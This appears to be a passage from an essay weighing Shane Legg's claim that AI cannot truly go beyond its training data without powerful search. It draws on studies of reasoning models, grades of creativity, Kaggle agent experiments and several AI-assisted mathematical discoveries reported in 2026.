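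Together these papers suggest that Yue and colleagues found a real weakness in the standard training of 2025, but not a permanent limit on reinforcement learning. The limit also depends on how many tries the model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number, even random text would include a correct solution. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) is subtitled "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", and a few decisions can matter a great deal. If a solution depends on five choices that the base model makes 1% of the time each, it will get all five right about once in 10 billion tries. Training that makes each choice likely lets the model solve a problem that it couldn't solve in practice before, even though the solution was always strictly possible.

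### The narrow and broad readings of "search"

If Legg meant tree search at run time, as his AlphaGo example suggests, then reasoning models have bypassed his requirement. DeepSeek's model learned to reason well without tree search. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a plan by outside researchers for reproducing OpenAI's reasoning model o1, had suggested that search might play an important role both in training and when the model answers.

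If by search Legg meant generating possibilities and checking them, reasoning models do this during training, and often again while they work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg later co-wrote with Hutter and 12 others, takes a view close to this reading. It says that learning can be seen as a search through possible models of the world, and planning as a search through possible futures. It also says that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, and that progress comes from searching more efficiently. It says it is an open question whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to make decisions in the way that AIXI's explicit planning does.

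This definition is too broad. If all learning is search, then a language model trained only to predict text is also a product of search, because its training was a search for weights that predict well. Legg's contrast between AlphaGo and the language models of 2023 would disappear, and nearly any system that learns would meet his requirement for search.

A reading between these two keeps the contrast by requiring a system to generate candidates and select among them by some test other than resemblance to human work, such as winning a game or passing a proof checker. AlphaGo and DeepSeek's model both do this, but a model trained only to predict text does not. The claim would be false if even one model trained only on prediction wrote down a real discovery at its first attempt.

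## Whether AI has gone beyond its training data

Nearly any long sentence a language model writes is one that nobody has written before. Legg meant more than this by systems that "truly step beyond their training data", since he granted that language models could already blend. Testing his second and third premises therefore requires a scale that separates blending from higher degrees of novelty.

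### Four grades of novelty

Most of the scale comes from Margaret Boden's division of creativity into three kinds, which Nair and colleagues used to argue against Legg. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas. Exploratory creativity works within a conceptual space, such as the rules and conventions of a game or a science. Transformational creativity changes the space so that people can think things they could not have thought before.

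Demis Hassabis uses a similar scale. In a 2023 talk, as Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, recount, he distinguished interpolation, extrapolation and invention. Interpolation fills the gaps between known examples, extrapolation goes past them, and invention produces something of a new kind. The two scales match roughly:

| Grade | Boden | Hassabis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
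| Copying | – | – | Reciting a poem from the training data |
| Blending | Combinational | Interpolation | Harry Potter as a Kanye West rap |
| Finding something new within given rules | Exploratory | Extrapolation | Move 37 |
| Changing the rules | Transformational | Invention | Inventing Go |

Legg and Hassabis apply different standards. Legg treated Move 37 as real creativity. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, called it a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box, but wrote that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. A new proof of an old conjecture could meet Legg's standard but not Hassabis's. Boden's view supports Legg's lower standard. She pointed out that Nobel Prizes go to ingenious problem solving within a science, and that much of the best human work explores a conceptual space without transforming it.

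### The language models of 2023

Budd and Scarfe collect several tests of the models Legg was talking about. GPT-4 beat people on three tests of divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a common object. But on practical puzzles, such as heating a pizza in a hotel room with an iron, foil and a few other objects, people beat GPT-4 and six other models, although GPT-4 came close. Another study rated a text as more original the harder it was to piece together from snippets of existing writing. Professional writers and historical figures consistently scored higher than ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

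Budd and Scarfe conclude that language models' creativity is highly derivative. They argue mainly that a model that met its training objective perfectly would memorize its data, so a real model produces something new only because it is too small to store everything. They compare this to trying to write out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory and getting it wrong. They think reasoning models have the same flaw, because their chains of thought imitate how people write about thinking.

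Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, offers the best reply by separating the training objective from the resulting system. The objective determines what training rewards, but not what a network must learn to earn the reward. A network too small to store a million worked sums may do best by learning to add, and it will then correctly answer sums it has never seen. Lin also distinguishes the range of text a model could produce from any one sample. A typical chatbot's bland style comes largely from its tuning, instructions and sampling settings, and prediction alone doesn't make it inevitable.

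The argument is even weaker against reasoning models. DeepSeek's model learned to reason without worked examples, so imitation can't fully explain its reasoning.

Still, generalizing to new sums is far from making a discovery, and none of these tests showed a 2023 model making one by itself. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published soon after Legg's interview, used language models to find new solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics. It had the models write programs, ran the programs, and built on the best. That fits Legg's view well, because the language models proposed candidates and the discovery came from searching through them. His second premise is too strong if "blend" rules out learning general rules, but it is close to right about what 2023 models produced without help.

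### More novelty, but not better results

Psychologists usually define creative work as both new and useful, but work can be one without the other. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, measured novelty and usefulness separately on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given dataset. They ran agents based on GPT-5 and on Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. For each competition, each agent got eight runs of up to eight hours each. The agents already used a simple tree search, which kept extending whichever complete solution had scored highest.

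To measure novelty, the team compared each solution with between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions to the same competition. A program picked the most similar human solutions, and GPT-5 then rated how different the agent's approach was on a scale from 0 to 4. The team scored human medal winners the same way, using solutions submitted after the competitions had ended.

| Who produced the solutions | Average novelty |
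|---|---|
| Human bronze medalists | 0.29 |
| Human silver medalists | 0.52 |
| Human gold medalists | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B agent | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 agent | 1.42 |

High scores could have meant that the agents' solutions were irrelevant to the task. To check, the team scored solutions written for a different competition, which averaged 2.39. GPT-5's solutions were therefore unusual but still addressed the right problem.

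Yet only 17 of GPT-5's 80 runs reached medal level. Among people, solutions that won higher medals were more novel, but novelty did not help the agents in the same way. After 87% of the 92 very novel but low-scoring attempts the team examined, the agent kept refining the same approach, and the median change in its score was zero. In one run, on diagnosing diseases from photographs of cassava leaves, the agent reached the top novelty rating by its fourth attempt and then got the same accuracy six times in a row.

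More elaborate search did not help either. The team tried greedy, Monte Carlo and evolutionary search with Qwen on three of the competitions, and all three methods soon reached similar levels of novelty and performance. This was a small test with a modest model, and GPT-5 was no longer a leading model by 2026. But the result is some evidence against the view that search is the main thing AI lacks. These agents could search and see their scores, but they still had trouble telling which unusual ideas were worth pursuing.

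### Four discoveries

By December 2026, AI had produced many results that were new and correct. The four below differ considerably in how the search worked, how the results were checked and what humans contributed.

**Matrix multiplication.** AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses several language models to improve a program, scores each new version, and includes the best ones in the next round of prompts. Budd and Scarfe describe its best-known result, a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64, and the previous record, 49, came from an algorithm Volker Strassen published in 1969. The saving grows with size because the method also works on blocks of a larger matrix, so a 16×16 product takes $48^2 = 2{,}304$ multiplications instead of $49^2 = 2{,}401$. People chose the problem and supplied the measure of success. Hassabis called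 this AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment", and it is the closest match to Legg's example, with language models in place of AlphaGo's policy network.

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

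The strategy came from humans. *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, in Quanta Magazine, explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into a cascade that breaks down. The prize problem requires a smooth force, but the force in their combined solution was not smooth. The new proof overcame that obstacle.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. Staff gave some groups of agents versions of the problem that called for a proof, and gave other groups versions that called for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used the company's coding tool, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas between groups.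 The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems for almost a year. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, and that OpenAI did not answer when asked whether the model had trained on those sessions.

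OpenAI said that rumors had prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It also said that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's.

If the model trained on those drafts, it went less far beyond its training data than it seems. But the drafts could not have given it the whole answer, because the pair had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Scientific American noted that the two teams used similar methods for Navier–Stokes, which could be because both drew on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

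A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight (length, for example) that connects every point in a network. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song showed in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* how to find one in time proportional to the number of links, without making random choices. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe earlier algorithms that came close. One was as fast but made random choices, and Bernard Chazelle's avoided them but was slower by a factor that grows extremely slowly. Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had proved that their own algorithm was optimal without knowing how fast it ran. If the new algorithm also works by comparing the weights of links, theirs must have run in linear time all along.

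In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra). They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the work. We can't tell from this how many failed ideas came first.

Also in November, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson describes the result as a proof of the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. The proof is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone because a mathematician worked with the model, and anyone who steers a model toward some approaches and away from others is doing part of the search.

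All four results are discoveries by the standard Legg applied to Move 37. They are also of the same grade, because people had already posed the questions and settled what would count as an answer. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, argue that agents built on language models can't yet reach the transformational grade, because they choose each step by sampling from a statistical model of human language. This underrates selection, since AlphaGo also drew its candidate moves from a model of human play, and its search still found a move that people would hardly ever make. But Franceschelli and Musolesi give good examples of transformational creativity, such as a new kind of geometry or an unprecedented artistic style, and none of the four results is like that.

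### A failed attempt to invent a training method

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI set two models a task closer to everyday research, which was to invent an AI training method as good as one people had recently developed. Neither model succeeded, despite many experiments.

Like the Kaggle study, this test shows that search is not enough. The models could try ideas and measure the results, but they still missed what people had found. Feedback may partly explain why the results differ from those in mathematics. Lean can check definitively whether each step of a proof is valid, while a training experiment costs money and can give a misleading result at a small scale.

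### From using search to needing it

The successes can't establish Legg's third premise, that no system will truly step beyond its training data without powerful search. Developers add search because it helps, so nearly all the systems that make discoveries will have it, whether or not they need it. To show that search is necessary, researchers would have to try the same model on the same problem without it. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work includes no such comparison. It also doesn't show that 10,000 agents were necessary, since nobody knows whether 1,000 would have failed.

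Later results needed far less computation. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that OpenAI published answers to 377 open mathematical questions in October 2026. All but two took modest computation, and the average was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. These problems differ from Navier–Stokes, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Hassabis's view that a better model needs less search.

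The model solved about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. Choosing the successes from such a list is a kind of selection, but it doesn't help the model solve any particular problem. The same is true of a proof checker that only examines the finished proof. The checker becomes part of a search when the model tries something else after a rejection.

Three hours is still long enough for many failed attempts. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reported that OpenAI got GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture by telling it not to give up, which in practice meant telling it to keep searching.

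A clear counterexample to Legg's claim would be a model trained only to predict text making a discovery on its first attempt. Researchers would have to choose the problem in advance and check that the answer wasn't in the training data. The model would also have to succeed often enough to rule out luck, because a system that makes thousands of guesses will occasionally get one right.

No language model has clearly gone beyond its training data. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe one of the closer cases, in which GPT-5.2 simplified a set of expressions in theoretical physics, found a pattern in them and proposed a general formula. That looks more like insight than a long search, but GPT-5.2 is a reasoning model, so reinforcement learning had already shaped what it would propose.

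Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is not a language model, is a better candidate. It learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, and it predicts the structure of a new protein directly, without exploring a large number of possible folds. Hassabis writes that it has now done this for all 200 million proteins known to science, far more than people had ever determined. If producing correct answers that nobody had before is enough, AlphaFold 2 went beyond its training data without powerful search, and Legg's third premise is false. Legg could fairly reply that its predictions are the same kind of answer as its training examples, which makes it a superb case of interpolation and doesn't affect his claim about hidden gems.
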